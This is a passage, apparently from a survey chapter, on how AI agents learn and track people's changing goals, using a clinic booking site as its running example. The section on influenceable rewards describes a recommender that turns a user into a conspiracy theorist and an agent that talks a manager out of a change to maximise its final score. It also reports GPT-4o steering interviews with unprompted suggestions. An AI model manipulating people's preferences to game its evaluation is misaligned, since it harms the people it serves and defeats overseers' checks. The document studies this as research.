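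Better data are hard to get. *Software Requirements Change Taxonomy* (Ernst, 2011) reviews a study in which Sharon McGee and Des Greer recorded changes throughout a 16-month government project. McGee said the company had found the research time-consuming, and she doubted it would agree to a second study.

Low volatility in documented requirements can mean that they no longer match what people need. Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues (2008), in *Requirements Change*, distinguish changes in what people need, in what they think they need, and in what the document says. A manager can stop the third kind by refusing every request, but the project may then finish on time and deliver something that no longer suits anyone. Davis and colleagues argue that documented requirements should change about as fast as needs do. They illustrate the argument with graphs that have no scales, but do not test it.

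### Kinds of change

Harker, Eason and Dobson (1993), in *The change and evolution of requirements as a challenge*, proposed an early classification. Ian Sommerville adapted it in the University of St Andrews' *Enduring and volatile requirements*, replacing two of their five volatile classes, which concerned adaptation and migration, with one for compatibility:

| Type | Why it changes | Clinic example |
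|---|---|---|
| Enduring | It seldom does, because it comes from the organisation's core activity | Patients need appointments with doctors and nurses |
| Mutable | The organisation's surroundings change | An insurer starts to require approval before a first visit |
| Emergent | The customer understands the system better as it develops | The manager realises that parents will book for their children |
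| Consequential | The new system changes how people work | Receptionists with fewer calls to answer want a list of missed appointments to follow up |
| Compatibility | Other systems or processes change | The clinic replaces its records software |

McGee and Greer sorted changes to requirements by source. For a clinic's website, for example, a change could come from the market (a rival clinic offers online booking), the organisation (two clinics merge), the project vision (the manager decides that the site should also sell health checks), the specification (someone notices that "appointment" should include telephone consultations) or the solution (the calendar software can't handle shared rooms). In their project, changes from the organisation and the vision tended to cost more but were also worth more to the customer.

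Nurmuliani and colleagues recorded each change's type (addition, deletion or modification), reason and origin. For example, a design review might lead to a request to add reminders because the first specification had missed them. The main causes they found were changing customer needs, company policy and the developers' growing understanding of the product. In *Strategies for managing requirements creep*, Jones (1996) likewise attributed changes in requirements to attempts to automate work that people only partly understand.

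### Four causes that look alike

Suppose the agent records in January that the site is for new patients, and in March it receives a message that the site is for existing patients. At least four different things could have happened:

| Cause | At the clinic | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed | A new practice nearby has taken most of the new patients | A dated event that other people can confirm |
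| The person learned | The manager read the telephone log and found that most callers were existing patients | The clinic is the same, but the manager has seen something new |
| The agent misunderstood | In January, the manager said "people who are new to booking online" | The original words also fit the March request |
| A different person answered | The clinic's owner sent the March message | The manager would still give the January answer |

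The agent could ask the manager what changed, but people can misremember what they used to want, so it needs the original words, with the speaker's name and the date. In the survey by Zowghi and Nurmuliani, projects with more user representatives had more volatile requirements, which hints that goals often change because a different person is speaking. Company records may not show why a goal changed, because the change forms that Nurmuliani and colleagues examined contained little information about reasons.

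The agent should respond differently to each cause. If the world changed, it should check every requirement that depended on the old situation. If the manager learned something, it should recheck other early answers on the same subject. If the agent misunderstood something, it has reason to doubt how it read the rest of the conversation. If the owner and the manager disagree, they need to talk, because the later message doesn't automatically replace the earlier one.

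### A goal that moves

A standard assistance game draws the goal θ once and keeps it fixed. This suits a misunderstanding, where the goal stayed the same and the agent misread the answer. If two people disagree, the model needs a separate goal for each. If the world changed or the manager learned something, the manager's earlier and later answers may both have accurately reported what the manager wanted at the time, but an agent that assumes a fixed θ must treat one of them as a mistake.

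If one in ten of the manager's answers is wrong, as before, the answers "new patients" in January and "existing patients" in March cancel out. The agent's probability that the goal is to serve new patients returns to 0.6, so it builds for them and ignores the manager's latest instruction.

The alternative is to give the goal its own dynamics. Let P(θ′ | θ) be the probability that goal θ has become θ′ since the last answer. Before it interprets a new answer, the agent updates its old belief:

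*b*(θ′) before the new answer = the sum of P(θ′ | θ) × *b*(θ) over all goals θ

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the goal switched between January and March. The agent's probability that the goal concerns new patients then falls from 0.93 after the January answer to 0.76 just before the second answer. Hearing "existing patients" lowers it to 0.26, so the agent builds what the manager now wants.

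The agent should give a manager's later answers more weight than the early ones, even if the manager's deeper goal, such as a clinic that runs smoothly, stays the same throughout. In that case, the manager would still be learning what serves the goal, so the later answers would be more reliable.

Old answers also lose weight when nobody says anything. If the goal switches with probability *c* each month, the belief after *t* months is:

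0.5 + (*b* − 0.5) × (1 − 2*c*)^*t*

With *c* at 0.05, asking the same question again gradually regains its value. The right site is still worth 100 and the wrong one 20:

| Months since the answer "new patients" | Belief in new patients | Value of asking again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 13.7 |
| 12 | 0.62 | 22.3 |

Asking subtracts 5, so the agent should ask again after three months. If the goal were fixed, the value of asking again would stay at zero however long the agent waited. A single event can also make asking again worthwhile immediately. If a change of owner brings a 30% chance that the goal switches, the agent's belief drops to 0.67 and asking again is worth 18.2.

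The 5% monthly rate is an assumption. The volatility studies can't supply it, because they count changes of purpose and changes of detail together, and purposes probably change less often than details.

### When the agent can change the goal

So far the goal has changed independently of the agent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose actions can also change it. In the paper's model, θ stands for the person's whole state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The probability of the next θ depends on both the agent's action and the current situation. The agent knows θ and how it changes, so asking questions would not help. The difficulty is that different versions of the same person evaluate an action differently, and someone must decide which version counts.

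In the paper's main example, a recommendation system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state, Bob rates this at −100. Once he has seen them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further showing at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to the natural Bob, and the system maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step. Showing him conspiracy theories yields a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two, and +100 after three. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected at the start.

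Changing whose ratings count does not solve the problem:

| Whose ratings count | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Shows him conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories even if it plans only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves the natural Bob alone, but would keep a Bob who began as a conspiracy theorist that way |
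| Every possible Bob's, each of whom must do at least as well as with no system | Nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, including one that uses the preferences Bob would have developed without the system. Each one either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system can do little good.

One proposed remedy is to make systems short-sighted, so that they gain nothing from changing people. Researchers had disagreed about whether this works, and Carroll and colleagues show why. A short-sighted system would avoid influence that benefits the system only after several steps. But clickbait earns clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

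Another reply is that the influenced Bob's opinion obviously shouldn't count. Carroll and colleagues answer that the same numbers can describe influence that people would welcome. They would also fit a pupil who hates piano practice and comes to love it. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, someone has to make a moral judgement to tell them apart.

Carroll and colleagues concede that their examples are tiny. The examples show that each rule can fail, but not that real systems often fail this way. The definition of influence also needs a baseline in which the system does nothing, which can be hard to specify. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

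The same incentive could arise at the clinic. Suppose the agent has finished a site for new patients when the manager decides that it should be for existing ones. Redoing the site subtracts 20 from 100, leaving 80. If the agent's score depends only on how satisfied the manager is at the end, the agent gets 100 by talking the manager out of the change. But the unchanged site is worth 20 when judged by what the manager wanted before that conversation. The agent should therefore record any new wish before arguing against it, and whoever evaluates the agent should check that record.

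### Tests with users who change their minds

In 2025, researchers began to test agents on changing goals. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 315 customer-service tasks in which a simulated customer moves from one goal to another, for instance from checking transactions to disputing one. An agent counted as having recovered if it acknowledged the new goal and did not hand the customer to a human. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the shifts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. But acknowledging a goal is easier than achieving it, and Claude had the highest overall task score on those tasks, 69.9% compared with 59.5% for GPT-4o.

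Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, converted existing test problems into conversations that end with the original problem, so the original answer key still applies. On the way there, the simulated user reveals two details late, revises two others and switches tasks twice. Nine models took part, and four of them show the range of results, in percentages of correct answers before and after the conversion:

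| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

The zero is misleading because GPT 5.1 used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through the code, while DeepSeek V3.2 had a limit of 200. There were only 50 repair problems, so GPT 5.5's drop from 86% to 80% is a difference of three problems.

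Some of these losses could arise because long conversations are harder in general. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 125 tasks in *When Users Change Their Minds*. The average score was 0.778 when the user gave the complete request in one message, 0.734 when the user gave it first and then only confirmed it over many turns, and 0.469 in conversations of the same length where the request changed. Most of the drop therefore came from the changes themselves.

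In the hardest version, users replaced each detail up to five times and withdrew up to five constraints. The share of fully correct solutions from eight models fell from 58–64% to 18–26%. Few clinic managers change their minds that often, but the models also did worse in the easiest version, with at most one replacement per detail and one withdrawn constraint. Claude Opus 4.7's share fell from 59% to 34% in that version.

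Zhang and colleagues then tried several remedies on conversations of medium difficulty. Their own, StateForge, has a language model keep a list of current requirements. It removes whatever the user has withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it:

| What the agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation, shortened by either of two existing tools | 0.354 and 0.392 |
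| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a perfect list | 0.549 |
| The final request alone | 0.778 |

Summarizing the conversation hardly helped, probably because a summary can keep both the old goal and the new one. Even with a perfect list of the current requirements, agents did much worse than with the final request alone, which suggests that the old conversation still misled them. After a major change, an agent may therefore do better in a new session that contains only the current requirements.

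In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed code, software tools or requirements while coding agents were working, in 120 scenarios. All 17 systems succeeded less often than when nothing changed. When the change affected the agent's tools or session, or made evidence it had already gathered out of date, no system succeeded both with and without the change. *TurnFlow* (2026) found that models were good at keeping track of many constraints but much less reliable when the user's goal shifted or the task kept growing.

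Two other benchmarks distinguish kinds of change more finely. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupts web tasks with additions, revisions and retractions. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives agents the same final requirements either all at once or in stages, with or without fault reports from the user.

In most of these tests, the user announces the change, sometimes with a phrase such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". The tests therefore measure whether an agent follows a change it has been told about, which is easier than suspecting a change and asking about it. A manager whose plans have changed may not think to tell the agent.

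### Reasons, triggers and reversible decisions

The agent can prepare for changing goals by recording a reason with each requirement, as well as who stated it, when and in what words. Suppose it records that a clinic's site is for new patients because they can't get through by telephone on Mondays. If the clinic later hires a second receptionist, that reason may no longer hold, and the agent can ask whether the requirement still stands. The agent should also note which design decisions depend on each requirement, so that it can find them if the requirement is dropped.

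The agent can use the type of requirement to decide when to ask again. Enduring requirements rarely need to be rechecked. The agent should check mutable and compatibility requirements after an event such as a new insurance rule or a change of software, emergent ones after the manager has seen a draft, and consequential ones after people have used the site for a few weeks. It should also ask again before any step that is hard to undo, if enough time has passed to make the old answer less reliable. The question should again be neutral, such as "Who is the site for now?"

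Some changes will still come as a surprise, so it helps to keep decisions reversible. Suppose the agent can build the site so that its opening page is easy to replace. Doing so lowers the site's value by 2 but reduces the loss from a change of purpose from 20 to 5. The flexible design is worthwhile if the chance of such a change is above 2 ÷ 15, or about 13%. At a switching rate of 5% a month, the chance passes 13% after about three months.

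## Learning goals from drafts and behaviour

An agent that keeps its decisions reversible can show the clinic manager a draft early and learn from the reaction. It can also learn from what people at the clinic do, without asking them anything. Both methods reveal some of what questions miss, but each can mislead the agent in a different way.

### Judging instead of describing

Judging a draft is easier for the manager than describing a booking site that does not exist, because the manager only has to notice that something is wrong. Describing the site requires imagining it, thinking of everything that matters about it and putting each point into words. For example, "Patients register before they book" sounds harmless in a conversation, but a manager who tries the draft while pretending to be a parent with a feverish child may object before finishing the registration form.

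A draft therefore helps most with knowledge that people can use but cannot easily express. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) reports that earlier requirements research found prototypes helpful when stakeholders could not state a requirement themselves or had not settled it yet. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites similar research on crowdsourcing, in which people who gave out work online began with a vague idea of what they needed and improved their instructions after seeing the workers' first, often wrong, results.

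### Two experiments with prototypes

*Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) reports the classic experiment. Seven teams of two or three students at the University of California, Los Angeles, had ten weeks to build the same program, an interactive tool that estimates the cost of a software project. Four teams first wrote a requirements specification and a design. The other three skipped both documents but had to demonstrate a prototype halfway through. The researchers then tried each product and scored it from 0 to 10 on four qualities.

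Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the averages and add two Danish teams, five students in all, who built the same tool in 1990 with a mixture of specifications and prototypes:

| Average per team | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) | Mixed, 1990 (2 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 | 743 |
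| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 | 7.17 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 | 7.84 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 | 6.00 |

The prototyping teams matched the specifying teams' total score with 44% less work. Their programs did less and crashed more easily, but people found them easier to use. Kwan and Berry's *Specify First or Build First?* gives one reason the programs were smaller. When someone proposed a feature, a specifying team would happily add it as "just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would promise it only if there was time.

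The comparison was not entirely fair. The prototyping teams averaged 53 months of programming experience, compared with 36 for the specifying teams, and had fewer documents to write. At least two thirds of the code in each group dealt with the user interface, the part of a program that a prototype shows best. The Danish scores are not directly comparable with the others, because those students had better tools and fewer competing courses, and two of their three judges were their own supervisors.

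The experiment also provides little evidence about how to find out what somebody wants, because the formulas for the cost estimates were already in a book and no client had undisclosed wishes. It shows that building early changes the product, not that it reveals goals. Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, offered another explanation for the success of both methods: each makes developers think the problem through twice. If they are right, an agent might gain much of the benefit by writing a careful specification and then starting afresh, without showing anyone a draft.

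Kwan and Berry also summarise two surveys of software companies by MacCormack and colleagues, each covering 29 projects. In one, industry observers tended to rate products more highly if they had reached customers earlier for feedback. In the other, projects with early prototypes had higher productivity and fewer defects. These are correlations from questionnaires, and well-run companies may be more likely to make prototypes.

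*Requirements Elicitation Methods based on Interviews in Comparison* (Rueda, Panach and Distante, 2020) reports a family of four experiments that came closer to the clinic's problem because the teams had to question a client. The experiments recruited 167 Spanish undergraduates in teams of up to six. An instructor played a client who wanted software for a hotel, an airline or a cruise company. Each team met the client two to four times, usually for about half an hour, and then wrote a specification. Of the 30 teams in the analysis, 9 held unstructured interviews, 10 drew paper prototypes and showed them to the client, and 11 used joint application design, a workshop format in which each member has a fixed role, such as leader or scribe.

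| Measure | Reported order | p |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of requirements | Most with prototypes, fewest with unstructured interviews | 0.02 |
| Overlapping requirements | Most with unstructured interviews, fewest with workshops | 0.03 |
| Time to write the specification | Longest with workshops, shortest with unstructured interviews | 0.05 |
| Requirements about what the system does | Most with prototypes | 0.68 |
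| Requirements about qualities such as speed or security | Most with workshops, fewest with prototypes | 0.10 |
| Share of the client's requirements found | Prototypes slightly ahead | 0.17 |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. The paper's discussion also calls the prototypes' lead in functional requirements significant, but a p-value of 0.68 means chance could easily have produced it. The tests show that at least two of the three methods differ, but not which ones.

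The first and last rows matter most for an agent. Teams with prototypes wrote down more requirements, but did not find a significantly larger share of what the client wanted. Rueda and colleagues note that many of the extra items were not among the client's requirements. A draft may prompt people to add things as well as remember them. The experiments were also too small to rule out a real advantage. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 102 teams to reliably detect even a large effect. Each team also scored its own specification, although the instructors checked the results.

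### What a draft hides

Making a draft means deciding hundreds of details that nobody has discussed. If the agent shows the manager a site with a registration page, a calendar and green buttons, the manager may spend the meeting on the buttons. The referring doctors may not come up, because they don't appear on the screen.

Rueda and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in their experiments, and that the prototypes drew attention away from requirements about speed, security and similar qualities. The difference was not significant, so the evidence is weak, but the explanation is plausible because a paper drawing doesn't show how fast the software would run. *Identifying Explanation Needs* recommends interactive prototypes for finding quality requirements, since they imitate real use. An agent that can produce working software could therefore avoid this gap by letting the manager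 click through the draft.

People also overlook errors in plain view. In a pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, 21 people each judged three answers from an AI assistant. One answer was correct, one broke a rule stated in the task, and one misreported a source. Only six people spotted the broken rule, and one spotted the factual error. A manager's approval of a draft is therefore unreliable evidence of what the manager wants, and the agent should not take silence about a feature as consent to it.

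The agent can reduce both problems by asking the manager to complete a task with the draft, such as booking a first appointment for their mother. This tests whether the draft serves a purpose, whereas asking "What do you think?" invites remarks about its appearance.

### Watching people work

In observation, the analyst watches the work where it happens. At the clinic, the analyst sits beside a receptionist for a morning and writes down who calls, what the receptionist looks up and where the work stalls. The analyst sees a list of direct numbers for referring doctors taped to the monitor. The manager never mentioned these doctors and the receptionist would not have thought to, but the analyst can now ask about the list.

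Goguen and Linde recommended observation because it can reveal knowledge that people never mention or cannot put into words. The analyst still has to ask questions afterwards, since watching shows that the receptionist puts some callers first but not how the receptionist recognises them.

Observation has limits that more watching does not remove. It shows how people work now, so it cannot reveal what patients would do with a site that does not exist yet. A morning at the desk will probably miss rare events, such as a complaint about a lost record. People may follow the rules more closely when watched, and patients' right to privacy restricts what an observer may see.

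An agent usually observes people through records rather than in person. The clinic's telephone log might show eleven calls in one morning from the same doctor's office, which would point to the missing goal without taking any of the manager's time. But a log contains only what the software was built to store, so it leaves out the caller's tone of voice.

### An assistant that learns by watching

In an assistance game, an assistant can learn how to help a person by watching them. Laidlaw and colleagues built such a game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. The person has to build a particular house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, which allows more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. The person sees the finished house as a transparent outline, while the assistant sees only what the person does.

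Each correct change to a block earns both players a point and each wrong one loses a point. If the assistant thinks that a certain block belongs in a certain place with probability *p*, placing it therefore earns this much on average:

expected points = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

If we ignore later effects, the assistant should place the block when *p* is above one half and otherwise wait for more evidence. It can help before it knows the plan for the whole house. For example, it can dig the foundations as soon as the person has marked their outline, and leave the decorations until later.

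No computer can update a separate probability for each of 10<sup>400</sup> houses. AssistanceZero, the researchers' training method, approximates the calculation by adapting AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go:

1. A neural network reads everything that both players have done so far. It predicts which type of block belongs at each position, what the person will do next, how many points are still to come and which actions look promising.
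2. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves. It estimates the points for each move by averaging over the houses that the network considers likely.
3. The assistant takes the action that the search favours, in many games at once, alongside a simulated person.
4. Training then corrects the network's predictions, using the real house, the simulated person's actual moves, the points earned and the actions that the search preferred. The cycle starts again with the improved network.

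Separating prediction from action was essential. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that had to learn both at once from the points alone. Most early guesses were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. With the same simulated person, the best PPO version built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%.

The researchers then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times. The first was for practice. In the other four, whose order varied, they built alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with a model that had learned by imitating human players. Participants did not know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness, the human expert 4.0 and the imitation model 1.7. They also placed and broke significantly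 fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than they did alone.

Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. A correction like this takes the person little effort and shows the assistant what is wrong with a concrete draft, in this case the half-built house that both players kept revising.

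The participants worked from a transparent outline of what they were building, which never changed, but the clinic manager has no such outline. The experiment therefore tested whether an assistant can infer a goal its user already knows, not whether it can help somebody discover one. The assistant also could not ask questions in words. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to chatbots by treating each message as an action and a written task as the hidden goal, which should reward useful clarifying questions, but they have not tested this.

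### How rational the agent assumes people are

The simulated person in training is the assistant's answer model, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared several. Two kinds assumed that people pursue their goal well, one of them allowing for random slips. Others imitated recordings of five people over 18 games, and the last kind combined imitation with some planning. The table shows how much of a house each kind finished when working alone:

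| Builder | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly rational, with random slips | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Rational planner | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The rational models built three times as much as real people in the first three minutes and predicted people's individual moves badly. The researchers then tested each assistant with all the simulated people. The assistants trained with rational models did worst, and those trained with the combined models did best. An agent that assumes people act efficiently will treat every pause and detour as evidence of their goals.

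The usual remedy is to allow for random slips, as Bıyık and colleagues did for choices between two movements. This fails when mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the agent sees the clinic manager start work by opening the list of new patients on five mornings in a row. The agent assumes that a manager who wants a site for new patients does this 70% of the time, and one who wants a site for existing patients does it 30% of the time. Each morning therefore multiplies the odds in favour of new patients by 7 ÷ 3, and after five mornings the agent's probability for new patients has risen from 0.6 to 0.99.

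But the records software may open that list by default. If so, the manager would do the same thing whatever the site was for, and the probability should stay at 0.6. The agent expects 99 from building at once but would get 68 on average. It also sees no reason to ask, and watching more mornings would only make it more confident.

### When goals and errors look the same

Better data cannot solve this problem in general. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two parts. The reward *R* says how good each action is in each situation. The planner *p* turns that reward into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

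π = *p*(*R*)

For any behaviour and any reward, some planner (a rule that turns rewards into behaviour) would produce that behaviour from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the same behaviour. So even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not rule out any reward from that knowledge alone.

Suppose a receptionist always chats with callers for several minutes. At least four explanations fit every call:

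| What the receptionist wants | How the receptionist acts on it | What the site should do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contact with patients | Sensibly | Keep the telephone number prominent |
| Short calls | Badly, being unable to end a conversation | Move as many bookings online as possible |
| Nothing in particular | Out of habit | Nothing that this behaviour can reveal |
| The opposite of personal contact | By always choosing the worst action | Move as many bookings online as possible |

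Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the last two explanations, though they sound absurd, can't be ruled out by preferring simpler ones, as scientists normally would. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and "The receptionist wants nothing and simply does this" needs little more. A realistic account of the receptionist's wishes, habits and biases is longer. Putting a minus sign before both the reward and the planner turns that account into its opposite and adds almost nothing to its length.

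This part of the argument is less strict than the first, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and the researchers have to assume a "reasonable" one. They also accept that existing methods work well on many well-defined problems. But the result rules out an agent that learns goals from behaviour with no assumptions about how people make mistakes. The researchers call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share some, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

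The theorem also applies to asking, because an answer is a kind of behaviour. "The site is for new patients" is evidence about the goal only if the agent assumes that people usually mean what they say. But that assumption is much safer than most assumptions about why a receptionist chats, and the agent can use it to check the others. It could ask, "I noticed that calls often last several minutes. What happens in them?"

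### When a draft costs cents

Prototypes used to take days of a developer's time, so analysts asked first and built later. If an agent can draft the clinic's site for a few cents, the main constraint is the manager's attention. Some people already plan this way. When Petridis and colleagues asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long project, once for a colleague and once for an AI system, a few of the more advanced instructions for AI had several agents compete, because the agents' time seemed almost free. The researchers recommend that AI systems show rough drafts to help people discover what they want, but they did not test this.

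At the clinic, the agent can ask a neutral question, show one draft or show two. Suppose that drafts and revisions cost nothing, and that the manager's time subtracts 5 for each question and 5 for each draft. The site is for new patients with probability 0.6, so a single draft would be for them. The right site is worth 100 and the wrong one 20, as before. The last column assumes that the manager answers the question correctly 80% of the time, accepts a wrong draft half the time when shown only one, and picks the right one of two drafts 95% of the time:

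| What the agent does | If the manager makes no mistakes | If the manager makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Asks who the site is for | 95 | 79 |
| Shows one draft, for new patients | 95 | 79 |
| Shows a draft for each group | 90 | 86 |

If a manager knows the answer and can say it, showing two drafts wastes time. The drafts are worth showing if comparing them makes the manager's choice more reliable than a spoken answer by more than 5 ÷ 80, or about 6 percentage points. Rough sketches lower that threshold. If the time spent looking at each sketch subtracted only 2, two sketches would be worth 96, more than asking the question, even when the manager knows the answer and can say it.

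Showing the manager a single draft is like asking the leading question "I take it the site is mainly for new patients?" Accepting a wrong draft does as much harm as agreeing with a wrong suggestion. Offering two drafts removes the bias towards the agent's first guess, but the drafts still cover only goals the agent has thought of. If the site is for referring doctors, two drafts for patients fail in the same way as a question with two wrong options, unless the manager feels free to reject both.

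The reliabilities in the table are assumptions, and recent experiments with people do not provide measured values for them. In *CLARA* (2026), six people used image-generating systems to tidy a desk, organise a floor and arrange a kitchen. They rated the standard system, which produced a picture without asking questions, notably lower for matching their intentions and for overall satisfaction. Zheng and colleagues found that people were more satisfied and felt better understood when the assistant asked first, although they checked its plans less carefully. Both studies compared asking first with producing a single result immediately, and neither tested whether people do better still when they choose among several drafts.

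Simulated users are a poor substitute for real users when comparing drafts with questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes earlier tests of image generation in which the simulated user had access to the intended picture and could answer questions about it. Such a user can't learn anything new about what it wants from a draft, so these tests will tend to favour questions.

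Until better evidence exists, the agent can choose between asking and showing drafts based on what the manager can likely put into words. Managers can usually state a purpose, so the agent should ask an open question about it before showing anything. They are less likely to be able to describe how a booking should feel to a nervous first-time patient. Two rough drafts that differ in one important way will probably teach the agent more about that than another question would. The agent should say that both drafts may be wrong and ask the manager to try a booking in each.

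## How well language models interview people

After a neutral opening question, an agent has to follow up on the answer, cover the remaining topics and judge when it knows enough. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well language models do this, at first with people and then mostly with simulated users.

### Interviews with people

In *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025), GPT-4o interviewed 33 people, mostly computer science students. Each read a role description and then played either the owner of a hair and nail salon who wanted appointment software or the owner of three ski resorts who wanted a booking system. In 16 interviews, GPT-4o had a three-sentence prompt with instructions to "bombard" the stakeholder with questions but ask only one at a time, or two on the same topic. In the other 17, it had a much longer prompt that added a five-step procedure and advice based on the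 mistakes novice analysts make.

Raters checked the interviews for mistakes such as overlong questions or a missing summary. Korn and colleagues compared these ratings with those from an earlier study of 18 interviews by students who had been trained to avoid the same mistakes. GPT-4o made about as many mistakes as the students did. Matching students is a modest standard, and the comparison is rough because different people rated the two sets.

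With the short prompt, GPT-4o fully uncovered 61% of the requirements on the researchers' lists and partly uncovered another 13%. The long prompt did no better. These figures can't be compared with the 35% and 42% that students in Madrid achieved, because the Madrid lists had more than fifty detailed items each, while the lists in this study had eight and twelve broad ones. The study also didn't measure how many of the same requirements a human interviewer would have found.

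GPT-4o sometimes supplied the answers itself. With the short prompt, 15% of its questions introduced ideas nobody had mentioned, such as a loyalty programme for the salon, and Korn and colleagues noticed that these suggestions could steer the conversation. In one interview with the long prompt, it asked how a customer would make a booking, and when the interviewee was unsure and asked for help, it wrote out the whole procedure. A reader of the final requirements couldn't tell which ones the person had wanted before the interview. GPT-4o also ended interviews quickly when people seemed impatient, and could then skip closing questions such as who else it should talk to, which at the clinic might have led it to the receptionists.

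The researchers also trained an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on transcripts of 50 student interviews. The trained model asked unclear questions and sometimes strayed from the interview's purpose. A version trained on only the ten best interviews did better but was still worse than GPT-4o with either prompt, which suggests that imitating novices is a poor way to learn interviewing.

Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, compared single questions from GPT-4o and human interviewers rather than whole interviews. Four trained interviewers had asked people how they find an apartment, a restaurant, a hiking trail or a clinic. GPT-4o read part of a conversation and wrote the next question. Online raters scored 20 of its questions about 0.2 points higher than the interviewers' own on a six-point scale for relevance, clarity and informativeness,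 but these differences could be due to chance.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o and a human analyst to write questions that each avoided a particular mistake, such as accepting an unclear answer or asking the interviewee for a solution. Raters preferred GPT-4o's question in 87 of 128 pairs, or 68%. The paper also reports a 93.5% chance that GPT-4o writes the better question, but its printed formula yields 73%. One analyst wrote all the human questions in this test, outside a live interview.

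No interviewee answered the new questions, so the raters could judge only how informative each question looked. The results show that GPT-4o could word a follow-up question at least as well as these interviewers, but not that it could choose the right subject, which was much harder for language models in the planning tasks described earlier.

### A test with 101 websites

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whole interviews on a larger scale, with a simulated client. Three doctoral students turned 101 website descriptions into complete lists of requirements, then wrote a short request for each that left out some details. For example, a client might ask for a site to search for stocks and generate reports, without saying how the search should work or what a report should contain. Each request lacked an average of 6.3 details about interaction (how people operate the site),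 content (what it shows) or style (how it looks).

The simulated client revealed a missing detail only when a question asked about it. Seven models conducted the interviews, with a limit of 20 turns and one question per turn. Each model did so once by answering directly and once by writing out its reasoning first:

| Model | Turns, direct | Details found, direct | Turns, with reasoning | Details found, with reasoning |
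|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 5.7 | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 5.5 | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 4.5 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 8.1 | 11% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 4.5 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 6.9 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 5.9 | 7% |

DeepSeek V3.2 found almost half of the missing details about interaction and content, but no model found more than 1% of those about style. Most models stopped after a few questions, with at least four fifths of the details still missing. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, it used nearly every turn but found no more details than models that stopped after four turns.

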